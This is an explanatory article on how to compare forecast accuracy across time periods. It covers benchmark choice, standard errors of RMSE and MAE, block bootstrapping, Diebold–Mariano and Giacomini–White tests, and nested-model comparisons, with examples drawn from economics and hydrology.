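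Finally, the benchmark should forecast reasonably well in both periods. Hewamalage et al. advise considering this whenever a score divides by a benchmark's error, because a poor benchmark can change the score by itself. The no-change forecast often performs poorly when a series is noisy because it treats the latest fluctuation as permanent. In *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation* (2019), Franses argues that the IMA(1,1) model is a better choice in many cases. This simple model forecasts with a weighted average of past values, giving more weight to recent ones. If it describes the series correctly and shocks are mostly temporary, the no-change forecast's RMSE can be well above the lowest achievable, and a model can have a low U2 just by smoothing out the noise.

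The benchmark can also be an autoregression, which economists often use to judge inflation forecasts from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. Using one can change the conclusion when persistence differs between periods. Suppose a model's U2 is 0.98 in the first period, when φ is 0.9, and 0.90 in the second, when φ is 0.2. The lowest possible values are 0.975 and 0.775, so the model's RMSE was less than 1% above the minimum in the first period and 16% above it in the second. The model was therefore closer to the minimum in the first period, even though its U2 was lower in the second.

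In practice, the forecaster has to estimate φ from data available before each forecast, because an autoregression fitted to the sub-period itself would use information that was unavailable to the model. If persistence suddenly changes, the estimate will be out of date for a while and the benchmark will be less accurate than usual. Reporting the benchmark's RMSE in each period next to the ratio makes this easier to notice. It also helps to add a second benchmark that fails under different conditions, such as the recent average alongside the no-change forecast. If the model's better period depends on which benchmark is used, the ratios probably reflect a change in the series.

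## How large a difference between two periods can arise by chance?

A sub-period's RMSE, MAE or U2 comes from a limited number of errors, so it would usually differ in another period of the same length, even if the series and the model behaved the same way. *Statistical parameters for assessing environmental model performance related to sample size* (2022) shows this with random subsamples from one set of errors. On average, the subsamples have the same MAE as the whole set, but individual ones can be well above or below it, especially when they are small. A reader can't judge this variation from the score alone, because an RMSE of 1.0 could come from 12 errors or 1,200.

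The usual measure of reliability is the standard error, which Harding, Tremblay and Cousineau (2014), in *Standard errors*, define as the standard deviation a statistic would have over a large number of samples. Suppose a model's true RMSE, the value it would approach if the same conditions lasted indefinitely, is 1.0, and the standard error for sub-periods of a given length is 0.2. About two thirds of sub-periods of that length would then have an RMSE between 0.8 and 1.2.

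### Standard errors for RMSE, MAE and U2

MSE is the mean of n squared errors. If the errors are independent, its variance is therefore the variance of a single squared error divided by n. That variance depends on the kurtosis,

κ = (mean of e⁴) / (mean of e²)²,

which measures how often very large errors occur. It is 1 when all errors have the same size, 3 for normal errors centred on zero, and higher for distributions with fat tails. If σ is the true RMSE, one squared error has a variance of (κ − 1)σ⁴, so the standard error of MSE is √((κ − 1)/n) as a fraction of its true value. Taking the square root roughly halves a small percentage change, which gives

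relative standard error of RMSE ≈ ½√((κ − 1)/n).

With κ = 3, this is 1/√(2n).

For MAE, Brassington's identity gives the variance of a single absolute error as RMSE² − MAE². Dividing by n and by MAE², and taking the square root, gives

relative standard error of MAE = √((RMSE/MAE)² − 1) / √n,

where RMSE and MAE are the true values. Their ratio for normal errors is √(π/2), so the result is 0.756/√n.

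Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, list the large-sample variances behind both formulas for several distributions. Ahn and Fessler (2003), in *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators*, derive the normal case for a standard deviation. They have n − 1 in place of n because a standard deviation measures distances from the sample mean, whereas RMSE measures them from zero. With 12 independent errors, the relative standard errors are:

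| Distribution of errors | Kurtosis | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 20% | 22% |
| Laplace | 6 | 32% | 29% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 41% | 27% |

With four times as many forecast errors in the sample, every figure would be half as large. The RMSE formula is a large-sample approximation, so the 41% is only a rough guide when there are a dozen errors.

For normal errors, MAE needs about 14% more data than RMSE to be equally precise. But Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate that the two measures are equally precise if just 0.175% of the errors come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the rest. Most economic and financial records probably contain more large errors than that, so MAE is usually the steadier measure across sub-periods. A user who is mainly concerned about large errors may still prefer RMSE.

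U2 is a ratio of two RMSEs, and a large surprise usually raises both. If the model's errors and the no-change forecast's errors are jointly normal with correlation ρ,

relative standard error of U2 ≈ √((1 − ρ²)/n).

With 12 errors and a correlation of 0.8 between the model's errors and those of the no-change forecast, the relative standard error of U2 is 17%, slightly less than for RMSE. A U2 of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 1.26, so the model could be much better than the no-change forecast or clearly worse.

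For normal errors, the chi-squared distribution gives an exact confidence interval for RMSE. In the invented table at the start, model A had an RMSE of 1.0 over 36 calm months and 3.0 over 12 crisis months. The 95% intervals are 0.81 to 1.30 and 2.15 to 4.95. The second extends much further upwards because a sample of 12 errors can easily leave out the largest errors the model makes. Harding and colleagues advise against the corresponding interval for a variance with fewer than 20 observations, because its upper end was far above the range of the estimates in their simulations. Comparing the interval with the spread of the estimates seems the wrong test, because the interval is meant to contain the true variance, and with normal data it does so 95% of the time at any sample size.

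### How far apart must two RMSEs be?

The variance-ratio test, or F test, compares two periods by dividing the larger MSE by the smaller. If the errors are independent, normal and centred on zero, and the true RMSE is the same in both periods, statisticians know the distribution of this ratio exactly. Taking square roots gives the factor by which one RMSE must exceed the other to be significant at the 5% level:

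| Errors in each period | Factor |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.37 |
| 120 | 1.20 |

With 12 monthly errors in each period, the RMSE could be 80% higher in one period without the difference being statistically significant. Even if the true RMSE is 50% higher in one of two such periods, the test detects this only about a quarter of the time. Model A's threefold increase is well above the threshold for significance, which is a ratio of about 1.5 for 12 crisis months and 36 calm ones. This supports only the claim that A's errors tend to be larger in conditions like those of the crisis. Comparing A with B on the same dates requires a different test.

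The thresholds are too low when the errors have fat tails. At κ = 9, the logarithm of the ratio between two RMSEs has twice the standard deviation that the test assumes. In large samples, identical conditions then produce a "significant" difference about a third of the time, and about 21% of the time at κ = 6, instead of 5%. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because the threshold shrinks as fast as the spread of the ratio. With 120 errors in each period and κ = 9, the threshold should be a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.20.

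A forecaster could estimate κ and adjust the threshold, but κ is hard to estimate from a short record. The sample kurtosis of 12 errors cannot exceed 12, whatever the true value, and it is usually too low because a sample this small often lacks the very large errors that determine κ.

### Why 120 errors may be worth only 40

Errors close together in time often resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an independent error would. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the correlations between squared errors one step apart, two steps apart and so on, the effective sample size for MSE is approximately

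n / (1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + …)).

Suppose the squared errors follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5. Their correlations at successive lags are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1, so the effective sample is a third of the nominal one. For two periods of 120 months, the threshold then rises from 1.20 to about 1.37, the value for 40 independent errors in each period.

In financial series this dependence usually comes from clustered volatility, where large errors follow large errors even when nobody can predict their signs. A forecaster who checks the errors themselves for correlation may find none and wrongly conclude that they are independent. Clustering also gives the errors fatter tails. The earlier mixture of normal errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3 has a kurtosis of 4.9, although the errors in each half have a kurtosis of 3.

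Forecasts several steps ahead create dependence even when volatility is constant. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each change is an independent shock, a forecast h steps ahead misses the next h shocks. Two forecasts made k steps apart share h − k of those shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 1 − k/h. For normal errors, the correlation between the squares is (1 − k/h)². Putting these values into the formula gives an effective sample of

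3hn / (2h² + 1).

Ten years of monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead are therefore worth about 15 independent errors, not 120.

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, divides the Bank of England's inflation forecasts into two periods of 20 quarters, 2014–2018 and 2019–2023. At horizons of four quarters or more, the correlation between consecutive errors is between 0.82 and 0.94. It falls below 0.5 for errors four quarters apart, so Coroneo considers the dependence weak enough for formal tests. Coroneo still raises the 5% critical value from 1.96 to 2.57 for comparisons with a benchmark. By the random-walk formula, 20 four-quarter forecasts are equivalent to about seven independent ones.

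A set of weather forecasts can also contain fewer independent observations than forecasts. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) explains that errors tend to be small in years when most storms move through the trade winds at low latitudes, and can be larger when many forecasts are for storms in the westerlies further north. A season contains hundreds of forecasts but far fewer storms, and the storms may follow similar paths. The Center therefore uses five years of errors to describe its current accuracy.

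### Why short periods often look too good

RMSE is slightly too low on average in short samples because of the square root. Suppose half of all windows have an MSE of 1 and the other half an MSE of 9. The true MSE is 5, so the true RMSE is 2.24, but the average of the two RMSEs, 1 and 3, is only 2. For independent normal errors, the bias is about 1/(4n), or 2% with 12 errors and 6% with four. With fat tails it is roughly (κ − 1)/(8n), where κ is the kurtosis, which gives 8% for 12 errors with κ = 9. MAE doesn't have this bias because it involves no square root.

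The absence of rare large errors usually matters more. Suppose that each month a model's error has a 1 in 50 chance of being 10 in size and is otherwise 1 in size. Its true RMSE is 1.73. But 78% of 12-month windows contain no large error and have an RMSE of 1.00, while the rest have an RMSE of at least 3.04. No window gives a value near the true RMSE, and most make the model look much more accurate than it is.

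If a forecaster compares two such windows, there is a 34% chance that exactly one contains a large error. The RMSE of that window is then at least three times the other's, far above the threshold ratio of 1.81, even though conditions were the same in both. MAE varies less: it is 1.00 in a window with no large error and 1.75 in a window with one, compared with a true value of 1.18.

The Bank of England's record may contain a similar contrast. For forecasts four quarters ahead, Coroneo reports:

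| | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.87 | 2.39 |
| Median absolute error | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Largest absolute error | 1.73 | 7.35 |

The average error almost tripled, but the median rose by only 29%, so much of the increase came from a minority of very large errors, which accompanied the inflation surge of 2022. Treating the first period as seven independent normal errors gives a 95% interval for MAE of roughly 0.5 to 1.5, and MAE over the next five years was far above that range. Inflation may have become harder to forecast, or surges may always have been possible and the first period happened not to include one. Twenty quarters are too few to distinguish these explanations.

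### When a few floods decide the score

Hydrologists face an extreme form of this problem, because models of river flow often make their largest errors during floods. In *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological data set for the contiguous USA*, Newman, Clark and colleagues (2015) simulated daily flow in 671 river basins. In the median basin, the ten days with the largest errors accounted for 33% of the total squared error, and the worst 100 days for 70%. Leaving out those ten days would lower RMSE by 18%. Errors were most concentrated in dry regions with occasional heavy storms, and less so where much of the water came from melting snow.

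In 15 basins, a single day accounted for at least half of the squared error. If a hydrologist divided such a record into two equal periods and the remaining squared error were split evenly between them, the period with that day would have an RMSE at least 1.73 times the other's. Each half of a 15-year record has about 2,700 days, for which the variance-ratio threshold is only 1.04. The test would therefore give overwhelming evidence of a difference between the periods, even though one day caused all of it.

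Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, argue that hydrologists must measure this uncertainty whenever they compare models. One score they examined, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is 1 minus the ratio of MSE to the variance of the observed flows, which makes it a skill score with the average flow as the benchmark. Its uncertainty interval was more than 0.10 wide in most of the 671 basins, yet many studies treat much smaller differences in the score as meaningful.

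### Using a block bootstrap

When errors have fat tails and depend on each other, the simple formulas are unreliable. A common alternative is the block bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling stretches of the actual record:

1. Calculate the model's error and the benchmark's error on every date, and keep the two together as a pair.
2. Divide the sub-period into blocks of consecutive dates, long enough that errors in different blocks are nearly independent.
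3. Draw blocks at random until there are as many as in the original. The same block can appear more than once, and some will not appear at all.
4. Calculate RMSE, MAE and U2 from the errors in the drawn blocks.
5. Repeat the drawing and scoring at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each measure gives its 95% interval.

For U2, the forecaster should calculate the no-change errors before resampling. Otherwise the forecaster would treat the last value of one block as the value just before the next block, creating jumps that never happened. To compare two periods, the forecaster can resample each one separately and calculate the ratio of their RMSEs each time. If the interval for the ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

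The choice of block depends on how long the dependence lasts. *Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) uses whole days for solar power, with 181 blocks and 2,000 repetitions. Each block includes all sites and overlapping horizons for that day, so the many errors from a single cloudy afternoon aren't treated as independent. According to the paper, the interval doesn't fully account for dependence between consecutive days or for how the results might differ in another test period.

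Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models in 559 US basins in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*, using year-long blocks that started each October. They scored the models with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation with errors in the average and the variability of the flow. By score alone, almost every model ranked first in at least one basin. They then calculated a 90% interval for the best model's score in each basin and counted any model that scored within it as equally good. Four models were enough to cover 95% of the basins. One of these had the top score in slightly over 70 basins but was within the best model's interval in 362.

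This is a strong case against choosing a different model for every basin because of small differences in score. But the method probably exaggerates how similar the models are. All 36 were tested on the same floods, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together in a different sample of years. The difference between two models' scores can therefore be much more certain than either score.

The block bootstrap becomes unreliable when a period contains only a few blocks. The help page *bootjack function* gives a default minimum of ten years for the software Knoben and colleagues used. A 12-month crisis divided into three-month blocks has only four, which can form 35 different combinations. If one of these blocks contains the one very large error, 32% of the resamples will leave it out, and the interval will mostly reflect how often the others include it. Shorter blocks would give more combinations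 but break up the dependence the method is meant to preserve.

Resampling also can't produce an error larger than any in the window. In the example with one large error every 50 months, a window without one contains 12 errors of size 1. Every resample then has an RMSE of 1.00 and the bootstrap interval has zero width, although the true RMSE is 1.73. If the window covers a single crisis, resampling its months can't show how much the model's errors would differ in another crisis. With so few dates, it is often more informative to print every error and report how much RMSE changes when the largest one is left out.

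## What would show that one model suits one period and another model the other?

As with the river-flow models, the gap between two models' scores on the same dates can be much more certain than either score alone. To show that model A suits calm periods and model B turbulent ones, the forecaster has to measure this gap in each period and show that it changed. Some invented scores illustrate the calculations:

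| | Calm | Turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of A | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| RMSE of B | 0.55 | 1.90 |
| RMSE of A divided by RMSE of B | 0.91 | 1.11 |

The relevant change for the claim about A and B is the rise in the ratio from 0.91 to 1.11. Both models' errors are also several times larger in the turbulent period, but that has no bearing on the claim. For example, the Bank of England's average inflation error almost tripled between two five-year periods, yet Coroneo finds that the Bank's forecasts still significantly outperformed common time-series benchmarks.

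Suppose the two models' errors are normal with a correlation of 0.9 when both are scored on the same months. The earlier formula for the standard error of U2 applies to the ratio of any two RMSEs, so the ratio's relative standard error is √((1 − 0.81)/n), or 6.9% for 40 months. Scoring A on one set of 40 calm months and B on another would make the errors unrelated and raise the standard error to 15.8%. Using the same months for both models therefore reduces the standard error about as much as collecting five times as many forecasts.

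### The Diebold–Mariano test

The loss differential on a date is model A's loss minus model B's, where the loss is the squared or absolute error. If A misses by 2 and B by 1, the squared-error differential is 4 − 1 = 3. A positive differential means B's forecast was closer.

Diebold and Mariano proposed a test in 1995 of whether the expected differential is zero. Shin and Schor set out the calculation, which has four steps:

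1. Calculate the loss differential d on each of the n dates.
2. Take the average, d̄.
3. Estimate the long-run variance V. For one-step forecasts this is the ordinary variance of the differentials. For forecasts h steps ahead, add twice the autocovariances at lags 1 to h − 1, which measure how far differentials on nearby dates move together.
4. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄ / √(V/n). If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

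In the example, A's MSE minus B's is −0.05 in the calm period and 0.80 in the turbulent one. For normal errors centred on zero, with RMSEs a and b and correlation ρ, the difference in squared errors for one month has variance 2a⁴ + 2b⁴ − 4ρ²a²b². With 40 one-step forecasts in each period, the DM statistic is about −1.3 in the calm period and 1.4 in the turbulent one. A single test over all 80 months gives 1.3, which leans towards B and doesn't show that A had the lower MSE over the 40 calm months.

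The normal critical value of 1.96 is too low for short records, because it treats V as known when the forecaster has only estimated it. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997. It multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and takes the critical value from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 12 one-step forecasts, the original statistic then has to exceed 2.30 to be significant. For 12 forecasts made four steps ahead, it has to exceed 3.11.

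This correction still assumes that differentials more than h − 1 steps apart are unrelated. Newer "fixed-smoothing" versions allow for longer dependence by using more autocovariances, or another estimate of V that covers slow movements. They also raise the critical value to account for the noise in that estimate. Shin and Schor compare the versions by testing the Survey of Professional Forecasters' current-quarter forecasts of US output growth against a no-change forecast for 2007–2016 (40 quarters). The critical values below follow from the formulas in their paper.

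| Version of the test | Statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.79 | 1.96 |
| Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 |
| Declining weights on a few lags, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| Declining weights on more lags, fixed-smoothing | 2.26 | 2.64 |
| Cosine-based variance, fixed-smoothing | 1.83 | 2.78 |
| Periodogram-based variance, fixed-smoothing | 1.98 | 2.45 |
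| Averages of five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 |

The survey's advantage is significant in the first three versions of the test but not in the other four. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the versions disagree like this, and their simulations support the advice. With 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead and two equally accurate forecasters, the original test found a "significant" difference 16% of the time and the corrected one 11%, instead of 5%. The two fixed-smoothing versions they simulated stayed close to 5%. For one-step forecasts the original test was also close, at 4.7%.

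More lags alone don't solve the problem. When Shin and Schor used the longer set of lags but kept the normal critical value, the test was wrong 10–12% of the time.

No version of the DM test is good at detecting real differences in a short record. In simulations with 75 forecasts, where one forecaster was better and critical values were adjusted to give 5% false alarms, no version detected the difference more than 13% of the time on average. The simulated differences were small, but an insignificant DM statistic is still poor evidence that two models are equally accurate.

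How the forecaster fits the models also affects the test. McCracken (2019) shows in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* that refitting on the latest R observations can make differentials correlated up to R − 1 dates apart, even for one-step forecasts. With a 60-month window, the ordinary variance would miss up to 59 lags of correlation.

If a model is fitted only once and its estimated mean happens to be too high, it will be too high on every date, and collecting more forecasts won't average the error away. McCracken finds that the test then rejects far too often the hypothesis that two methods are equally accurate across all the training samples they might have had, and that it generally does so more often as the record gets longer. The test can still show that this particular fitted model was better than its rival, but not that the same method would win again with different training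 data.

### Significant in one period but not in the other

Finding that a model's advantage is significant in only one period is not enough to show that the model suits that period better, though this is a common argument. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, point out that such changes in significance are often not significant themselves. An earlier blog post by Gelman gives an example in which one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. The first is highly significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which could easily be chance.

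The mistake is especially easy to make when periods differ in length. Suppose A's RMSE is 9% below B's in both a 120-month calm period and a 12-month crisis. With the same correlation of 0.9, the advantage is 2.4 standard errors from zero in the calm period and 0.8 in the crisis. A forecaster who relied on significance would conclude that A's advantage disappeared in the crisis, although it was still 9%.

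Volatility can do this even when the periods are equally long. In Shin and Schor's results for output growth two quarters ahead, one fixed-smoothing version of the test gives a statistic of 2.52 for the survey against the no-change forecast in 1987–1996, and 1.23 in 1997–2006. Only the first is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is an average divided by its standard error, so doubling the standard error would also halve the statistic, even if the survey's advantage stayed the same. If the standard errors were equal in the two decades, the difference between the advantages would be only (2.52 − 1.23)/√2, or 0.9, times its own standard error. Test statistics or significance stars for each period are therefore not enough to tell whether the advantage changed.

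Researchers in other fields often make this mistake. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that males and females responded differently to something. In 111 of them, the authors had tested each sex separately and treated a difference in significance as a difference in response. Only 48 reported a direct comparison that supported the title.

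### Testing the change directly

A direct test measures A's advantage in each period and subtracts one from the other. The logarithm of the ratio of RMSEs is a convenient measure, because it treats the models symmetrically: swapping A and B only changes the sign. In the example,

calm: log(0.50/0.55) = −0.095
turbulent: log(2.10/1.90) = 0.100
change: 0.100 − (−0.095) = 0.195.

Each log ratio has a standard error of about √(0.19/n). If errors in the two periods are independent, the variances add up, so the change has a standard error of √(0.19/n + 0.19/n). Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives:

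| | 40 forecasts per period | 12 forecasts per period |
|---|---|---|
| Calm period | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Turbulent period | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Change between periods | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With 40 forecasts per period, neither model has a significant advantage in either period, but the change between periods is just significant at the 5% level. This is the reverse of Gelman's example, and it happens because A had the lower RMSE in the first period and B in the second. A's RMSE relative to B's rose by 22%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0% to 47%. With 12 forecasts per period, the interval runs from a 14% fall to a 72% rise, so the same RMSEs are very weak evidence of a change.

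Even the result for 40 forecasts relies on the errors being normal and independent across dates. If both models' errors have fatter tails than the normal distribution, with a kurtosis of 6 and the same correlation, the standard error typically grows by a factor of about √2, and the statistic falls from 2.0 to 1.4. Dependence between dates lowers it further. The block bootstrap can account for both if the forecaster applies it to the change in the log ratio.

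With more than two periods, the forecaster can compare every pair, making K(K − 1)/2 comparisons for K periods. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) compares groups in pairs and combines the p-values into one test to account for the multiple chances of finding a difference, such as six with four groups. The paper also adjusts for using the data to choose the groups. A forecaster who searched for the dates that best separate two models needs a similar adjustment.

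### Has the advantage changed, or reversed?

A significant change is a reason to switch models only if the better model also changes. To show this, the forecaster can run two one-sided tests, one of whether A is better in the calm period and one of whether B is better in the turbulent period. Both statistics must exceed 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold. The threshold needs no adjustment for running two tests, because a false claim is false in at least one period and would have to pass that period's test by chance. In the example with 40 forecasts, the statistics of 1.4 and 1.5 are both too low. With about 57 forecasts in each period, the same RMSEs would give statistics above the threshold in both.

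The forecaster also has to decide how to measure a model's advantage. One alternative to log ratios is the average squared-error differential, which is −0.05 in the calm period and 0.80 in the turbulent one. The turbulent period accounts for 94% of the 0.85 difference and nearly all of its uncertainty, with a standard error of 0.58 compared with 0.04 in the calm period. So the statistic for the change is 1.5, almost the same as the DM statistic for the turbulent period alone.

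The log ratio is the right measure of whether A's percentage advantage changed. The raw differential is better for showing whether the reduction in squared error from choosing A changed, which may matter more to someone whose losses rise with squared error. Either can change without the other. If the turbulent RMSEs were 2.00 for A and 2.20 for B, A would be 9% better in both periods, but its saving in MSE would rise from 0.05 to 0.84. In the earlier example where only the unpredictable variance grew, the saving in MSE stayed the same while the percentage advantage shrank.

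In each case, one model is better in both periods. A true reversal would change the sign of both the log ratio and the raw differential, because the two always have the same sign.

### A test for forecasters who want to switch models

A forecaster may want to know which model to use next month, not which was better in the past. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) proposes a framework for testing the hypothesis that nothing the forecaster knows today helps to predict which forecast will be more accurate.

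The forecaster chooses one or more variables that might predict the loss differential. Giacomini and White's 2003 working paper suggests business-cycle indicators, which could capture a difference between booms and recessions, or the models' recent relative performance. The test multiplies each differential by the variable's value when the forecast was made and checks whether the products average zero. Including many variables weakens the test if most of them are irrelevant.

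The simplest choice is a pair of period indicators, one equal to 1 in calm months and 0 otherwise, and the other equal to 1 in turbulent months and 0 otherwise. The test statistic is roughly the sum of the squared DM statistics from the two periods. In the example with 40 forecasts per period, it is about 3.5, well below the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two variables.

A significant result wouldn't have shown a change between periods either. The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate in both periods, so the test also rejects it when A is better by the same amount throughout. Regressing the differential on a constant and the turbulence indicator tests whether the advantage changed. The coefficient on the indicator is the change in the average differential, 0.85 in the example, and its statistic is the 1.5 found above.

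Some econometricians have criticised the framework because its full hypothesis is so demanding. Let m be the mean of the outcome given everything known today, and let f and g be the two forecasts. Under squared error, the expected differential is

(f − g)(f + g − 2m).

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or m lies halfway between them. Two real models are unlikely to meet that condition on every date. Zhu and Timmermann show in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that the hypothesis can't hold when the forecaster estimates the models on a rolling window.

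The objection matters less for a test that uses only a period indicator, because two models can have equal average losses in calm months and in turbulent months without meeting the full condition. However, Giacomini and White's simple variance formula for one-step forecasts relies on the full hypothesis, under which loss differentials on different dates are uncorrelated. A long-run variance, as in the DM test, is safer.

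### Why the indicator must be available in time

The test and any switching rule both require a variable whose value the forecaster knew when making each forecast, such as whether last month's volatility was above a threshold set in advance. The official dates of US recessions don't qualify, because the committee that sets them announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. A forecaster can use those dates to describe how two models did in that recession, but couldn't have used them to switch models when it began.

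Giacomini and White suggest regressing past differentials on the indicator, using the indicator's current value to predict the next differential, and choosing the model with the lower predicted loss. In the example, the forecaster uses A when the indicator indicates a calm period, because the predicted differential is −0.05, and B when it indicates a turbulent one, because the prediction is 0.80.

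The gain from switching between models can be small. Suppose half of all months are turbulent and the RMSEs in the table are the true ones. The MSE is then 2.33 if you always use A, 1.96 if you always use B, and 1.93 if you switch perfectly. Switching improves on B by just over 1%, because A's MSE in calm months is only 0.05 lower than B's.

Mistakes quickly wipe out this gain, since each turbulent month that the indicator labels as calm adds 0.80 to the squared error. If the indicator mislabels more than about 6% of both calm and turbulent months, always using B gives a lower MSE than switching. If only a tenth of months are turbulent, the limit is about 37%. Switching can therefore be less accurate than always using B, even if A suits calm periods and B turbulent ones.

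### When one model contains the other

Forecasters often compare a simple model with a larger one that adds predictors to it. Econometricians call such models nested, because the larger one becomes the simple one if the coefficients on the added predictors are zero.

A DM test is hard to interpret here because it isn't obvious what "equally accurate" means. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) distinguishes hypotheses about the losses the models would have if the forecaster knew the coefficients' true values from hypotheses about their losses with estimated coefficients. Useless predictors have true coefficients of zero, so they do no harm in the first case, but in the second they add noise to the forecasts because their coefficients have to be estimated.

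Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show how this noise affects the comparison. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the simple and the larger model, and f₁ and f₂ their forecasts. Then

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)².

If the added predictors are useless, the first term on the right averages roughly zero. The second can only lower the result, so the larger model is expected to have the higher MSE. Clark and West therefore add (f₂ − f₁)² back to the differential on each date, average the results, and calculate a t-statistic. The test is one-sided, with a 5% threshold of 1.645, because the alternative is that the added predictors help.

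The adjustment can reverse the conclusion. Clark and West compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US GDP growth for 1985–2004 from an autoregression with those from a larger model that added an index of economic activity. When they fitted the models on a rolling window, the larger model had a slightly higher MSE, 3.93 against 3.89. The adjustment was about 1, and the adjusted t-statistic was 2.07. They concluded that the index contains useful information about growth.

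Rogoff and Stavrakeva (2008), in *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting*, object that researchers often misread such results as showing that the larger model forecasts better. In exchange-rate studies, the simple model is usually a random walk, which forecasts no change. They argue that when the larger model's forecasts are systematically too big or too small, the adjusted test shows only whether the exchange rate is a random walk. Researchers can reject that hypothesis even if the random walk has the lower MSE.

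The earlier example of exaggerated forecasts shows how. If the actual change is s + e, with variances of 1 for the known part s and 3 for the noise e, the no-change forecast has an MSE of 4. Suppose the larger model forecasts 3s, perhaps because the relationship was three times as strong in its training data. Its MSE is 4 + 3 = 7, so its RMSE is 32% higher. The average squared difference between the two forecasts is 9, so its adjusted MSE is 7 − 9 = −2. The larger model is therefore ahead by 4 − (−2) = 6 in the adjusted comparison, which would be highly significant with enough data.

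The adjusted test correctly indicates that s contains information a forecaster could use. Giving the model a weight of one third and the no-change forecast two thirds produces a forecast of s, with an MSE of 3. Rogoff and Stavrakeva agree that a significant result can point to a useful combination like this, but note that finding the right weight in advance has proved difficult. To choose between the two forecasts as they stand, they prefer the DM statistic or U2 with bootstrapped critical values.

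Studies also differ on how reliable the adjusted test is. In Clark and West's simulations, a test meant to have a 10% false-alarm rate had a rate of about 8% with the adjustment and typically less than 1% without it. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) found that the adjusted test was good at detecting useful predictors but had "relatively important size distortions", meaning that its false-alarm rate was noticeably off target.

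The test's one-sidedness matters when the larger model does badly. In *Clark-McCracken test*, a thread on the RATS user forum, a user reported an RMSE of 5.19 for the simple model and 6.58 for the larger one over 14 quarters from 2008 to 2011, and asked whether the simple model was significantly better. Todd Clark replied that these tests can reject only in favour of the larger model, and that if the test doesn't reject, the smaller model is the true one and the forecaster should use it. Using the smaller model is a reasonable working rule, but 14 quarters are far too few to show that the added predictors are useless.

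When comparing nested models across sub-periods, a forecaster should therefore use the unadjusted differential to choose a forecast for each period, and the adjusted one to test whether the added predictors contained information. For either differential, the evidence for a change is the difference between its averages in the two periods, not an adjusted test that is significant in only one of them.

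Estimation noise can also change which model is better from one period to the next. Suppose the larger model has four extra coefficients, and its added predictors would lower MSE by 0.05 if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. With an unpredictable variance of 1, the earlier formula implies that estimating four coefficients from 40 observations raises MSE by about 4/40 = 0.10, so the simple model is better by 0.05. By a later period the forecaster has 160 observations, estimation raises MSE by only 0.025, and the larger model is better by 0.025. The reversal is real, and the forecaster is right to use the larger model in the later period. But the larger model would have been just as good in the earlier period with the same amount of data.

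## How does the choice of dates affect the result?

Suppose a forecaster scores five equally good models in four independent sub-periods, so that only chance decides which has the lowest RMSE in each. The probability that the same model has the lowest RMSE in all four is 5 × (1/5)⁴ = 1/125. In the other 99.2% of cases, different models appear to suit different periods. On average, about three of the five models have the lowest RMSE in at least one sub-period.

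The most accurate model usually changes from one sub-period to another, even when one model is the best overall. For example, if a model has a 70% chance of being the most accurate in each of four sub-periods, and the results are independent, it has only a 24% chance of being the most accurate in all four.

One remedy is a stricter threshold for significance. Five models form ten pairs, so four sub-periods give 40 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 40, which leaves 0.125% for each comparison, and a test statistic must then exceed 3.23 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but the tests then miss many real differences.

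### Why agreement between measures adds little

If RMSE, MAE and U2 all favour model A in a sub-period, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Within a sub-period, the usual U2 always ranks models in the same order as RMSE. MAE adds a little information, but it averages the same errors. If two equally good models have normally distributed errors, RMSE and MAE favour the same one about 80–90% of the time by chance alone, and nearer 80% when the two models' errors are very similar.

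Results at different horizons also overlap. If a series is a random walk, the error of a two-month forecast includes all of the error of the one-month forecast for the same outcome. Success at both horizons is therefore weaker evidence than success on two unrelated sets of outcomes.

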